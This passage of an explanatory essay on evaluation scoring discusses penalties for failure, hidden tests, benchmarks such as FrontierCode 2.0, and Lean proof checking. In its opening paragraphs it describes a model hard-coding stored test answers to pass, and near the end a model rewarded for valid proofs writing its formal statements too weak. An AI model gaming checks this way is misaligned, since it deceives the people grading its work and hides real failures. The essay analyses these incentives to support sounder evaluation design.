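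The remedy for guessing, a penalty for failure, doesn't work here by itself. Suppose a model can't find a general solution. It can report that it failed and score 0, or store the expected answers and be certain to score 1. A penalty for failing the tests doesn't change this choice, because the stored answers pass. It can even make things worse by discouraging honest attempts. With a penalty of 3, an honest attempt that has a 60% chance of passing is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, while storing the answers is still worth 1.

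The penalty is useful only if graders can detect the imitation. They can do this with tests that the model never sees and can't change, since stored answers will usually fail on new inputs. If an imitation loses 3 points when caught and earns 1 when missed, reporting failure is the better choice when graders catch more than a quarter of the imitations.

Some newer benchmarks still score work as pass or fail, but they fail some bad work that older ones would pass. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks from real open-source projects and, according to Artificial Analysis, grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Another benchmark, for legal work, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every listed criterion.

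### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematician can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks whether the proof is valid, meaning that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. All valid proofs are equally good for establishing the theorem, so the fine measure also has only two values. The right-or-wrong score therefore ranks all plans correctly, including gambles.

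Guessing does no harm in this setting either. The checker rejects wrong proofs, so nobody comes to believe them, and an error is no worse than giving no answer, apart from the computing time. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one valid proof in 500 attempts is over 99%, and the checker will identify it. A model that answered a medical question 500 times would leave the user with hundreds of wrong answers and no way to find the right one.

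Proofs of this kind can now be very large. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that the theorem is true, so the value of this work is that a computer can now check the proof.

The score is too coarse when people want a proof to do more than show that its theorem is true. A readable proof may also explain why the theorem holds and suggest how to extend it, while another valid proof may run to thousands of lines that nobody can follow. As in the running example, the success rate can then rank methods in the wrong order. It would put a method that finds unreadable proofs 95% of the time above one that finds readable proofs 80% of the time.

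The checker also can't verify that the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose somebody wants to prove that an accounting program never lets a balance, income minus spending, fall below zero. If they represent the amounts in Lean as natural numbers, subtraction never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement is then true of any program, and the checker will accept a one-line proof of it even if the program lets the account be overdrawn.

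Mistakes that make a statement too strong are easier to notice than mistakes that make it too weak. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If somebody forgets the word "positive", the statement is false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and nobody will find a valid proof. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the intended one, so a successful proof doesn't reveal the mistake. A model that is rewarded for valid proofs and also writes the statements therefore has an incentive to make them too weak. People can remove that incentive by setting the statement in advance, but they still have to read it and the definitions it uses.
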